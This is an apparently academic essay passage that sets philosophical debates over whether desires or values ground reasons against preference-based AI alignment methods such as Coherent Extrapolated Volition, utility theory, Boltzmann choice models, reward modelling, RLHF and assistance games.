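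Rachel Cohon gives the example of someone who simply wants to stick a finger in some goo. She thinks this desire supplies no reason, because nothing about touching goo is worthwhile. Reitsma (2017), in *Yes, the Theory Is Abstemious, But*, contrasts her view with Susan Wolf's. Wolf thinks that a desire for something merely pointless might supply a reason, but that a desire for something bad, such as revenge, does not. Reitsma would sympathize with a desire to touch the goo, seeing it as a small protest against prim standards of cleanliness. But the desire would then have a point, and Cohon meant her example to be of a desire without one.

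Schroeder accepts that his formula implies that people have some absurd reasons. For example, it implies that someone who wants more iron in his diet has a reason to eat his car, because the car contains iron. Schroeder thinks this reason has almost no weight. He adds that when people say there is "no reason" to do something, they usually mean no reason worth mentioning, so what they say is poor evidence about whether very slight reasons exist.

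This answer works well when a more important reason weighs against the absurd one, as it does for anyone tempted to eat a car. But even a very slight reason is decisive when no reason counts against it, and the people in Parfit's examples have no opposing desire.

### The agony argument

Parfit's best-known argument against the desire-based view, in *On What Matters*, is about people who don't care about their own future pain. Sobel (2011) examines it in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. The argument goes roughly as follows.

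1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid being in agony later.
2. Someone might have no present desire to avoid future agony, even after learning all the facts and deliberating well.
3. On the desire-based view, that person would have no reason now to avoid it.
4. So the desire-based view is false.

Critics more often object that the desire-based view leaves some people with no reason to be moral. Sobel thinks the agony argument is harder to resist, because many defenders of the view are willing to say that only people with certain concerns have reason to be moral, but saying the same about avoiding agony is much less comfortable.

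Parfit thinks agony partly consists of intensely disliking a sensation, so a desire-based theorist can explain why someone already in agony has a reason to end it. Reasons to avoid future agony are harder to explain. Suppose Anna knows that a bad tooth will be agonising next week unless she sees a dentist, but she has no desire now to avoid the pain. She will badly want it to stop when it comes. Parfit says this future desire doesn't help the theorist, because only present desires supply reasons on the theories he is attacking.

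Parfit also relies on his later view that disliking a sensation is not a kind of desire. Sobel replies that Parfit's arguments show only that dislikes differ from some desires, such as the desire not to be in pain next week. In any case, if dislikes supply reasons, some reasons come from what people happen to favour or disfavour, which is the central idea of the desire-based view.

Sobel's main reply appeals to Anna's future reasons. He grants that information alone may not move her. As Henry Sidgwick put it, people can foresee a pain without feeling it, and some might stay unmoved even if they could feel it in advance. Sobel therefore adds what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. Anna will have a reason next week to be free of the pain, so she has a reason to ring the dentist today.

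Parfit might object that this principle tells Anna what to care about. Sobel answers that it only requires her to take account of whatever she will care about, without telling her what is worth caring about. It would apply in the same way if she were going to want to count grass.

The principle faces several difficulties.

- If future desires matter, past ones might seem to matter too. But the wish that Brandt's son had at six gives him no reason to ride a roller coaster at fifty if he has lost interest. Sobel replies that perhaps only a desire for something at the time one has the desire is an ultimate source of reasons. The man of fifty has no such desire, so there is no reason for the principle to transfer.
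- Thomas Nagel suggested that if people must take account of their own future concerns, there may be no good ground for ignoring other people's. Sobel replies that Anna is the same person next week, so those concerns are hers in a way that a stranger's are not.
- Someone may know that he will become cruel and want to torture people. The principle seems to give him a reason to start preparing. Sobel admits that cases like this, where a person's present values oppose his future ones, need more discussion.

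The future torturer is the most troubling of these cases. A value-based theorist can easily explain why Anna should prepare for her toothache and the future torturer should not prepare for his cruelty. Sobel would have to explain the difference by what the man wants now, but then it is less clear why Anna's present indifference to her toothache doesn't also count.

Sobel's reply also weakens the link between reasons and motivation. Heathwood's smoker example showed that someone who relies on Williams's argument can't simply count future desires as sources of reasons too. Sobel thinks Parfit's insistence on present desires makes sense only if his real target is Williams. If Parfit wants to reserve the name "subjectivism" for views like Williams's, Sobel is happy to give up the name. The view that remains still bases every reason on concerns that nobody has a reason to have.

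### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He chooses a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows the pain will be his and that he will mind it as much as anyone when it comes.

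Michael Smith argues that the man draws an arbitrary line, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than they could be. If so, ideal deliberation would remove his indifference, and a desire-based theorist could say that the man has a reason to choose Wednesday. Parfit answers that such a theorist can't call the line arbitrary. That would mean claiming that we have a reason to mind a pain less if it is milder, but not if it falls on a Tuesday. This is a claim about what is worth caring about, and the desire-based view was meant to work without such claims.

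Sobel replies that a defender doesn't need those claims. The man will have a reason on Tuesday to be out of pain, so by the Reasons Transfer Principle he has a reason now to prevent that pain. Philosophers also commonly require preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. This requirement restricts which combinations of preferences are rational but doesn't determine which drink is best.

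Sharon Street, by contrast, defends the man's indifference. She calls him an "ideally coherent eccentric", someone with bizarre aims but no false beliefs or inconsistencies. She thinks that once we imagine such people in enough detail, we either lose our confidence that they are mistaken or come to agree that they should do what they want.

This man is hard to imagine in detail. He is content with his choice on Monday but begs the surgeon to stop on Tuesday. If he foresaw this on Monday and told the surgeon to ignore him, he would look less like someone with an unusual outlook than like two people in conflict. If he wouldn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, it wouldn't be agony in Parfit's sense, and there would be little wrong with his choice. Street's method works better for people whose strange aims don't change.

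### The all-or-none argument

The agony argument is meant to show that some reasons don't come from present desires, which a hybrid theorist can accept. Parfit's other argument is meant to show that no reasons come from desires. Behrends (2016) quotes it in full in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, and in outline it goes like this.

1. If desires supply reasons, all that matters is whether an act would fulfil something the person wants for its own sake after ideal deliberation. It makes no difference what she wants.
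2. So either all such desires supply reasons or none do.
3. If they all did, someone could have decisive reason to put herself in agony for its own sake, or to waste her life.
4. Nobody could have decisive reason to do that.
5. So no desires supply reasons.

Parfit supports the third and fourth steps with the example of a person who wants to be in agony at some future time. She wants the agony for its own sake, not for sexual pleasure or because she thinks she deserves it for her sins. She still wants it after ideal deliberation, and it wouldn't prevent anything else she wants.

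Behrends points out that the second step doesn't follow. A prisoner locked in a tiny cell may want to visit Seattle, but his desire gives him no reason to do anything, because nothing he can do would bring him closer to Seattle. The same goes for someone who wants to draw a triangle with four sides. Behrends repairs the step to say that either all such desires *could* supply reasons or none could. This is enough for Parfit's purposes, because the person who wants to be in agony can bring that about.

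Someone might instead reject the first step and say that what a person wants does matter. Wolf's view allows this, since she thinks that desires for bad things supply no reasons even if desires for pointless things do. But Behrends thinks a desire-based theorist can't say this. Schroeder's Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he wants to dance, not because dancing is the right kind of thing to want. Donald Hubin proposes that a desire supplies a reason only if it doesn't conflict with the person's values. This avoids judging what the person wants, but it doesn't help here, because nothing Parfit's imagined person values counts against being in agony.

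Street in effect rejects the fourth step when she discusses coherent eccentrics. One of her examples is an imaginary woman who is perfectly consistent and well informed, and who wants a body so thin that she could not survive. Behrends stresses that this woman is very unlike real people with anorexia. Street compares her to a mountaineer who accepts a huge risk of dying to reach the summit of K2, and thinks we might end up telling the woman to go ahead.

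Behrends is unconvinced, because we may give up arguing with someone without agreeing that she has most reason to do what she wants. The two cases also differ, since the mountaineer only risks death while the woman would be certain to die, and climbing K2 is an achievement that takes skill. Behrends ultimately thinks both are mistaken, because they give up valuable lives they could have had.

He concedes that the woman has *some* reason to pursue her aim. If she were bound to die in one of two equally bad ways, her preference would settle which to choose, much as an attraction settles a choice between two bales of hay. So Parfit's fourth step is plausible only when the person could avoid the bad outcome.

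### Finding a reason on the other side

Most desire-based theorists would rather find a stronger reason against the agony than accept Street's conclusion. Agony involves intense dislike, so perhaps that dislike supplies one. Behrends answers that the person will dislike the sensation only once it has begun. The dislike will then give her a reason to stop, but on a view that counts only present desires, it gives her no reason not to start. Someone who accepted Sobel's transfer principle could say that her future dislike does give her a reason not to start. But the woman who wants to be fatally thin would still be a problem, because what she wants need not involve anything she will dislike.

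Schroeder has a more general strategy. He holds that an action promotes a desire if it makes the desired outcome even slightly more likely, so some actions may promote almost any desire a person could have. Agony, for example, would interfere with nearly every project, so nearly everyone has a reason to avoid it. Behrends thinks this may work for every actual person. But Parfit's imagined person has no desire that agony would interfere with, and a theory of reasons should apply to possible people too.

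Schroeder has since shown some sympathy for David Velleman's idea that nobody counts as an agent without certain desires. If Parfit's imagined person lacks one of these desires, she isn't an agent and has no reasons, so she isn't a counterexample. Velleman has suggested that all agents want to understand themselves. Behrends replies that any desire shared by all agents would have to be very general, and that adding a desire for self-understanding makes the problem worse, because someone who wants agony above all else would make more sense to herself if she pursued it.

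Behrends himself rejects Parfit's third step by adopting the hybrid view. Suppose a person's desire for agony supplies a reason of weight 3 to pursue it, and the badness of agony supplies a reason of weight 50 against doing so. She still has most reason to avoid the agony. All such desires can therefore supply reasons without any of them giving her decisive reason to hurt herself.

This works only if the desire can never outweigh the badness. If stronger desires supply weightier reasons, someone who wanted the agony enough might have a reason of weight 51. Behrends says we should reject any account of weight that allows this, just as we should reject the desire-based view for its verdict about her. But that doesn't explain why desires should weigh so little. If desires can only break ties, the explanation is simple. If they add to the other reasons, as Chang thinks, the hybrid theorist has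 to explain why what they can add is limited.

### Counting only corrected desires

Defenders of the desire-based view often say that the desires that matter are the ones people would have under better conditions. Williams's example shows the appeal of this. A man wants to drink what is in his glass, but he wouldn't if he knew it was petrol. Other philosophers have proposed more demanding corrections.

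- Richard Brandt counts desires that would survive what he calls "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear this way.
- Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. This makes the informed version an adviser, not a model to copy. A tourist with an upset stomach may want milk, but if he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, his informed self would want him to want water.
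- Smith requires a person's desires to be coherent and unified as well as informed. He also expects that fully rational people would come to agree about what to want in given circumstances.

Sobel explains why many theorists have followed Railton. A tourist who knows nothing about his illness has a reason to look it up. His fully informed self would not want to look it up for himself, because he already knows about it, but would want the tourist to. But the tourist may not care about finding out, so he may have a reason that motivates neither him nor his informed self. Sobel concludes that the best desire-based views must give up Williams's claim that sound deliberation could lead people to act on all their reasons.

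None of these proposals clearly deals with Parfit's cases. He stipulates that the person who wants agony still wants it after ideal deliberation, and it is hard to see which fact she could have missed. Smith's proposal would exclude her desire if every fully rational person came to agree about agony. But Smith would have to show that they would agree, and he could not assume in his argument that agony is worth avoiding.

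Correcting desires by adding information can also produce pointless ones. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, quotes an example of Hubin's in which vivid awareness of some facts about number theory makes a man want to put pebbles in his navel. The facts affect his brain in a way that has nothing to do with what they are about. It would be absurd to conclude that he has a reason to collect pebbles. A defender of the view that corrected desires supply reasons will want to count only changes that respond to the facts in the right way, but then has to say what the right way is.

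### Why correct a desire at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles a desire-based theorist to correct anyone's desires. We have reason to check a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to show the time and may be wrong. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, and we wouldn't have that reason to check.

The same seems to go for desires. If they are evidence of what is worth pursuing, it is obvious why informed desires are better than ignorant ones, but then the reasons come from what is worth pursuing. If desires are instead the source of reasons, it is unclear what is wrong with the ones people already have. A theorist might answer that counting only corrected desires gives more plausible verdicts, and Behrends points out that philosophers on both sides test theories against cases in this way. But plausible verdicts don't explain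 why correction should matter if there is nothing for desires to be right about.

Sobel's explanation is that a desire that rests on a false belief is partly a desire for something that doesn't exist. The man with the petrol wants the drink he imagines, not the one in his glass. When people are accurately informed, their desires are more fully for the thing as it really is. This explanation doesn't require the thing to be good independently of what anyone wants. It also fits Sobel's suggestion that desires have such obvious authority in matters of taste because people know exactly what they are tasting.

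This seems a good justification for correcting mistakes about what something is like. If Anna wants to try durian only because she imagines it tastes like mango, her desire isn't really for durian. Other corrections are harder to justify this way, because someone may know exactly what two things are like and still have desires that don't fit together well, as the Tuesday man does. The title of Enoch's reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, suggests that he has not accepted Sobel's defence.

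Some philosophers compare reasons to colours. Perhaps being red is just looking red to normal people in good light. The comparison shows that a property can depend entirely on people's responses, but only on those they would have under particular conditions. But we may have settled on daylight just because it is convenient, and convenience would not explain why someone should act on the desires she would have had under such conditions instead of the ones she has.

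### Doing without correction

Reitsma argues, against Marko Jurjako, that the petrol case does not require corrected desires. Jurjako holds that a person has most reason to do what he would most want to do after following a sound procedure. He worries that a simpler desire-based view would give the man decisive reason both to drink, because he wants gin and has good grounds to think he is holding some, and not to drink, because he doesn't want to be poisoned.

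Reitsma says these answer two different questions, one about what it would be best for the man to do, given what he wants and the facts, and the other about how well he is reasoning. He may be reasoning well, since waiters hardly ever serve petrol. But he wants gin, and drinking petrol won't get him any, so he should put the glass down. Similarly, a traveller in a hurry may sensibly take the shorter road without knowing that it is flooded, although the longer one would get him there sooner. In both cases, we can work out what it would be best to do from the desire the person has and the facts about how to satisfy it, without asking what an improved version of him would want.

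Schroeder's formula handles the case the same way, because drinking petrol doesn't make the man any more likely to drink gin. Reitsma adds that the improved version might mislead us. If the man learned what was in the glass, he might be so shaken that he never wanted to drink in a bar again, but that wouldn't show that he has no reason now to get a real gin and tonic.

If Reitsma is right, a desire-based theorist can avoid Enoch's challenge when someone is mistaken about how to get what they want. But the simpler view helps less with terrible desires, because the person who wants agony makes no such mistake. Reitsma allows that some basic desires may supply no reasons, but only on grounds that come from the person's other desires, and Parfit's imagined person has no other desires that would provide those grounds.

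### What people would want if they knew more

Some proposals for AI also rely on corrected desires. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligent system should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He gives several accounts of why handing over box A wouldn't help: Fred would be happier with box B; he would later regret choosing A; he wanted the box with the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed wrong; and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These accounts agree about the diamond, but they correspond to different views of where reasons come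 from. Fred's happiness might be valuable whatever he wanted. His mistake is about means, and Reitsma can correct it without imagining a better-informed Fred. Only the last account depends on what a better-informed Fred would choose.

The accounts give different answers in Yudkowsky's next example. Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, though he says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate no one. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. He adds that he wouldn't murder Steve for Fred in any case, and is only asking whether doing so would count as helping Fred.

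Here the correction comes from Fred's own wish to be a better person. Yudkowsky makes this a general rule, so that a person's volition counts only the desires that the person would want it to count. The rule partly answers Enoch, since it takes the standard for correcting desires from other desires. But suppose another man hates Steve and wishes he could get rid of his own scruples. Extrapolating his wish to change would make him more willing to kill. If the designers accept that result, they are treating him as Street treats her eccentrics. If they rule it out because murder is wrong, they are relying on the wrongness of murder rather than on what he would want.

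Yudkowsky's proposal might still block the murder, because the system is to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and at least Steve would object. But it would do so only because the man was outnumbered, so it would offer no protection if most people's extrapolated wishes agreed on something terrible. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a milder version of this worry. If idealised people approved of some well-meant deception, a system that followed their wishes would deceive. The paper instead proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that would hold whatever people wanted.

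The paper defends this standard by arguing that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed. This is close to Schroeder's strategy of finding reasons that nearly any desire would support, and it has the same gap, because both allow exceptions. The paper acknowledges that honesty may not serve every goal. If the standard must hold even where dishonesty would serve people's goals better, its authority in those cases has to come from something other than its usefulness.

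We also don't know whether people's corrected wishes would agree. Yudkowsky tells a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist come to accept each other's arguments and find that they want the same thing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the underlying idea that humanity shares a hidden goal which AI must help us discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. The same doubt applies to Smith's expectation that rational people would converge. Yudkowsky doesn't take agreement for granted, though, and wants the system to stop or call a programmer if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate.

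He is also wary of corrections that people wouldn't recognise. Among friends, he says, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". For an AI system he proposes a measure of "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. More distant wishes would count for less, especially when they call for action rather than restraint. This caution makes sense if corrected desires are only estimates of what is worth doing, because long extrapolations are likely to go wrong. But if corrected desires are the source of Fred's reasons, it is less clear why a desire that is hard to explain to him should give him a weaker reason.

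### Laundered preferences

Some economists and philosophers have proposed the less ambitious step of "laundering" preferences to remove the effects of bias. Similarly, some welfare economists ignore choices made under what they call "ancillary conditions", such as addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that all such methods rely on standards from outside the preferences. We can't tell from a list of someone's preferences what counts as full information, or whether her craving for a cigarette is a distortion or just something she wants. The paper adds that these methods can remove only obviously distorted preferences, and contribute little to a positive account of what people value.

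This is Enoch's challenge applied to a method of measurement. The challenge is fair for addiction, since a smoker may know all the facts and still want to smoke. It is less convincing for simple mistakes, because correcting Fred's choice of box requires knowing where the diamond is and that he wants it, but doesn't require a view about whether diamonds are worth having.

The paper extends its objection to methods that use people's preferences about their own preferences. A preference of this kind shouldn't automatically override the desire it is about, even though using it seems to rely less on outside value judgments, as when the smoker herself wishes that she didn't want to smoke. For example, a man who loves to sing might have learned as a boy that music is sinful, and still wish he didn't love it. He may have picked up that wish from his parents without ever examining it, whereas he knows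 well what singing is like. Most people would hope that he gives up the wish and keeps singing, but a system that always followed the higher-order preference would help him stop.

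## Why are artificial agents built and judged by preferences?

AI researchers rely on preferences partly for practical reasons, even though preferences need so much correcting. A designer can see people's preferences in what they do, or ask about them, and then turn the preferences into numbers for a computer to maximise. Relying on preferences also seems to spare the designer from needing a theory of what is good, which helps when millions of users disagree about that. And it lets people judge their own lives, instead of having to live by a programmer's idea of what is best for them.

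### Which attractions depend on where reasons come from

Of the attractions of using preferences, doing without a theory of the good depends most on the desire-based view. If Anna's desires are the source of her reasons, a system that knows what she wants doesn't need to know what is worth wanting. If her desires are only evidence, the designer needs some idea of what they are evidence of to tell good evidence from bad. There is also a political reason not to rely on such a theory, and it holds on either view. A company might believe that some ways of living are better than others but think it shouldn't choose between them for its customers.

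Letting people judge their own lives also has support outside the desire-based view. Darwall rejects that view but thinks that if an adult doesn't want broccoli, that is a reason to leave her alone. People also tend to know better than strangers what they will enjoy. But these points apply to choices about one's own life, and much of the data developers collect comes from paid workers comparing two answers to somebody else's question. Respect for a worker who prefers one explanation of a tax rule doesn't require a chatbot to explain tax her way, because she isn't deciding how to live. Her preference matters mainly as evidence of which explanation is clearer or more accurate.

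Preferences are practical to use whether or not desires supply reasons for action. They could be useful as indicators of reasons without creating them, just as a thermometer is useful without warming the room. But being easy to record doesn't make preferences good evidence, and what the resulting numbers mean depends on how someone arrived at them.

### From preferences to utilities

If Anna can rank a finite list of options without gaps or cycles, a utility function can represent her ranking by giving higher numbers to the options she prefers. The option she likes least gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. These numbers show only the order. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a way to use choices between lotteries to measure how much more someone prefers one option to another.

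The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You can choose Bangkok for certain, or a lottery that sends you to Cardiff with probability *p* and otherwise to Amsterdam. If you are indifferent between the two options when *p* is 3/4, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

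This works only if your preferences among lotteries fit together. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, you like C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If you rank B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that you like exactly as much as B.
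- **Independence.** If you like B at least as much as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery, and changing nothing else, never makes you like the lottery less.

Your preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function *u* represents you as always favouring the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

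EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would represent your holiday preferences just as well as 0, 0.75 and 1.

Transitivity is easier to defend than Independence. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a little for each swap and end up back where she started with less money. Independence is controversial because of an example from the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But many of them also prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400. The second choice is the first with $2,400 taken away from the same 66 tickets in both options, so the two preferences together violate Independence, and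 no utility function represents them both.

Completeness is doubtful for the reasons discussed earlier with careers and desserts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may neither prefer one of these nor be indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because people have to choose something. If it is a judgment about which option is better, people may have no such judgment.

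Even where all four conditions hold, the theorem doesn't explain why anyone prefers anything. Cardiff's utility is 1 because you prefer it, so the number gives you no further reason to go. The conditions also don't restrict what people may want, and Parfit's imagined person who wants to be in agony could meet all of them. The theorem is therefore neutral between the desire-based and value-based views. A value-based theorist can treat the utilities as a record of how good someone judges various things to be.

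### When choices are inconsistent

Real people don't always choose what they prefer. They get tired, misread a question or change their minds. Researchers therefore often assume a noisy version of utility maximisation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of human choice in alignment research. On this model, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice *c* rises with the exponential of its expected utility:

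P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

The number β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

With only two options whose utilities are U(A) and U(B), the rule becomes:

P(A over B) = exp(βU(A)) / [exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

Only the gap between the utilities matters. Researchers can set β to 1, which fixes the unit of measurement. The odds of choosing A are then exp(U(A) − U(B)), so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If people choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

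| Share choosing A | Odds | Gap in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

The gaps add up, so the rule also predicts how people will choose between options that nobody has compared. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2.2, and people should choose A over C 90% of the time. The prediction could fail if, for example, people judge A against B on accuracy but A against C on length.

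Developers usually have too few comparisons of any one pair of answers to work out the gap between the two scores directly, so they train a reward model to score any answer to a question. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the pairwise rule, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer). Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 75 choose A. A gap of 0 predicts that 50 will choose A, a gap of 1.1 predicts 75, and a gap of 3 predicts about 95. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit these choices exactly as well as scores of 6.1 and 5, because the gap is the same.

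Both methods produce utilities, but they measure different things. The holiday utilities come from the risks a person would take, while the gap of 1.1 comes from how often people choose one answer over the other. We can't tell from that frequency how much better the chosen answer is or why people chose it.

### Learning from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for the reverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to find a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose Anna regularly walks past an ice cream shop five minutes from home to reach one fifteen minutes away. If the system assumes she is roughly maximising reward, it will infer that something about the longer trip is worth ten extra minutes of walking to her.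 If she stops at the nearer shop one day, the system can use the noisy-choice rule to treat that as an exception.

These methods usually assume that the utility of a course of action is the sum of the rewards at each moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such a sum can't easily capture a desire to keep a promise. Going to the shop today keeps Anna's promise only if she promised last week to go, so the description of today would have to include that promise.

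*Assistance games* add interaction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", and Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) develops the same approach. In these games, a person and a machine share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn about it from what she does, and she can help by acting in ways that teach the machine.

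This can give the machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose Anna's assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants chocolate and a 40% chance that she wants vanilla. The right flavour is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so guessing chocolate has an expected value of 6. If the delay from asking subtracts 1, asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure she wanted chocolate, guessing would be worth 9.5, so it should bring the chocolate without asking.

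In an assistance game, Anna's choices are evidence only of her preferences, and her preferences determine what the machine should do. On the value-based view, her preferences would themselves be evidence of what is valuable.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task is better, even when they can't demonstrate the task themselves. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems to control simulated robots and play video games by asking people to choose between pairs of short clips. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same idea to make the language model GPT-3 follow instructions. Human raters ranked several answers to the same request, the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, and reinforcement learning then made the language model more likely to produce answers to which the reward model gave high scores. Ouyang's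 team said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to favour the answers people chose over the ones they rejected. It still relies on the pairwise rule.

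People can also use comparisons to judge finished systems. If raters see one answer from each of two chatbots and choose the first chatbot's answer 75% of the time, the same calculation puts the first chatbot 1.1 ahead. Some researchers also fit utilities to the choices that AI models make.

By 2026, comparisons were one of several inputs to training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, but it also pays crowd workers for "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data, examples of following instructions and data for reinforcement learning, and Google lists the same three kinds for its Gemma 4 models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions people's use of products such as ChatGPT, work by experienced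 professionals and synthetic data, but doesn't specify whether anyone compared answers. OpenAI credits that model's better alignment to changes ranging from its initial training data to how its answers were graded during reinforcement learning.

### Four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" for approaches that rely on some of the following claims:

- **Human behaviour.** People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
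- **Rationality.** To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- **Alignment with one person.** An aligned system acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- **Alignment with many people.** An aligned system acts so as to satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

They describe these as a cluster of views, not a single theory, and think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

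Someone can accept the claims about behaviour and rationality without thinking that desires supply reasons. Perhaps people act on their preferences but form them in response to what is valuable. And a rule for keeping preferences consistent doesn't imply that satisfying them is worthwhile.

The source of reasons matters more for alignment with one person, because on the value-based view Anna may prefer things she has no reason to want. A value-based theorist could still defend the claim as an account of an assistant's job. A waiter should usually bring what the customer ordered, even if he thinks another dish is better.

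Alignment with many people requires a way to compare their utilities, which the utility theorem doesn't provide. Suppose two people rank the three holidays the same way and are both indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. The theorem gives them identical utilities. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one may think of Cardiff as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot. Adding up their utilities therefore requires a further assumption about how one person's compare with the other's. Training a single reward model on many people's choices also combines their preferences, even if nobody has decided how much each person's should count.

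### How common is the approach?

In August 2026 Andrew Smart and colleagues tried to measure how far researchers rely on preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they read 94 papers on value alignment and answered the same questions about each. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

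The way they chose the papers makes some of these results less surprising. They began with four influential papers on human feedback or training on preferences, including those by Christiano's and Ouyang's teams. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, ranked them by number of citations and kept 94 that treated values as a central concern. Papers found this way are especially likely to use preferences and to maximise a reward. They note that utility maximisation is built into training on human feedback. The figures of 82% and 87% are therefore better evidence about research that builds on this kind of training than about alignment research as a whole.

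Two of the researchers answered the questions for each paper, and they often disagreed. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, 84% on utility maximisation and 75% on whether it defined values, but only 51% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The audit reports overall agreement of about 85%, but the rates it lists for individual questions average about 70%.

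A review with a different sample supports the complaint about definitions. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers, which they found mainly by searching a database for relevant terms. They set out to include papers that tried to define value alignment, but found that the definitions were often shallow and some were missing. This suggests that the vagueness isn't confined to papers about training on preferences, although the review concerns the meaning of "value alignment" rather than "values". They also trace one common definition, that alignment means coordinating the objectives of people and machines, to the 2016 paper on assistance games.

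A researcher can use preferences as a stand-in for values without accepting the desire-based view. Someone who asks doctors to compare medical answers may assume that the doctors can recognise good advice, not that an answer is good because they prefer it. Smart and colleagues asked whether papers treated values as preferences, but not whether those papers treated preferences as the source of people's reasons or as evidence of them. In some of the papers, language models made the comparisons instead of people. The desire-based view doesn't support replacing people's comparisons with these, because they don't record what any person wants. They can be useful only as evidence of what people would prefer or of which answer is better.

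## What does a system that learns preferences learn about reasons?

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes the aim of training on human feedback as bringing the learned model of people's preferences as close as possible to the true ones. A perfect result would be "a frictionless extension of human will". Suppose a system learned Anna's preferences perfectly. Whether it had also learned what she has reason to do would depend on where her reasons come from. The defenders of the three views have written little about machine learning, so we have to infer what their views imply about it.

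On the desire-based view, an accurate record of Anna's basic desires, corrected where necessary, captures what grounds her reasons. The system would still need facts about the world to know what she has reason to do. For example, it might know that she wants ice cream but not that the shop has shut.

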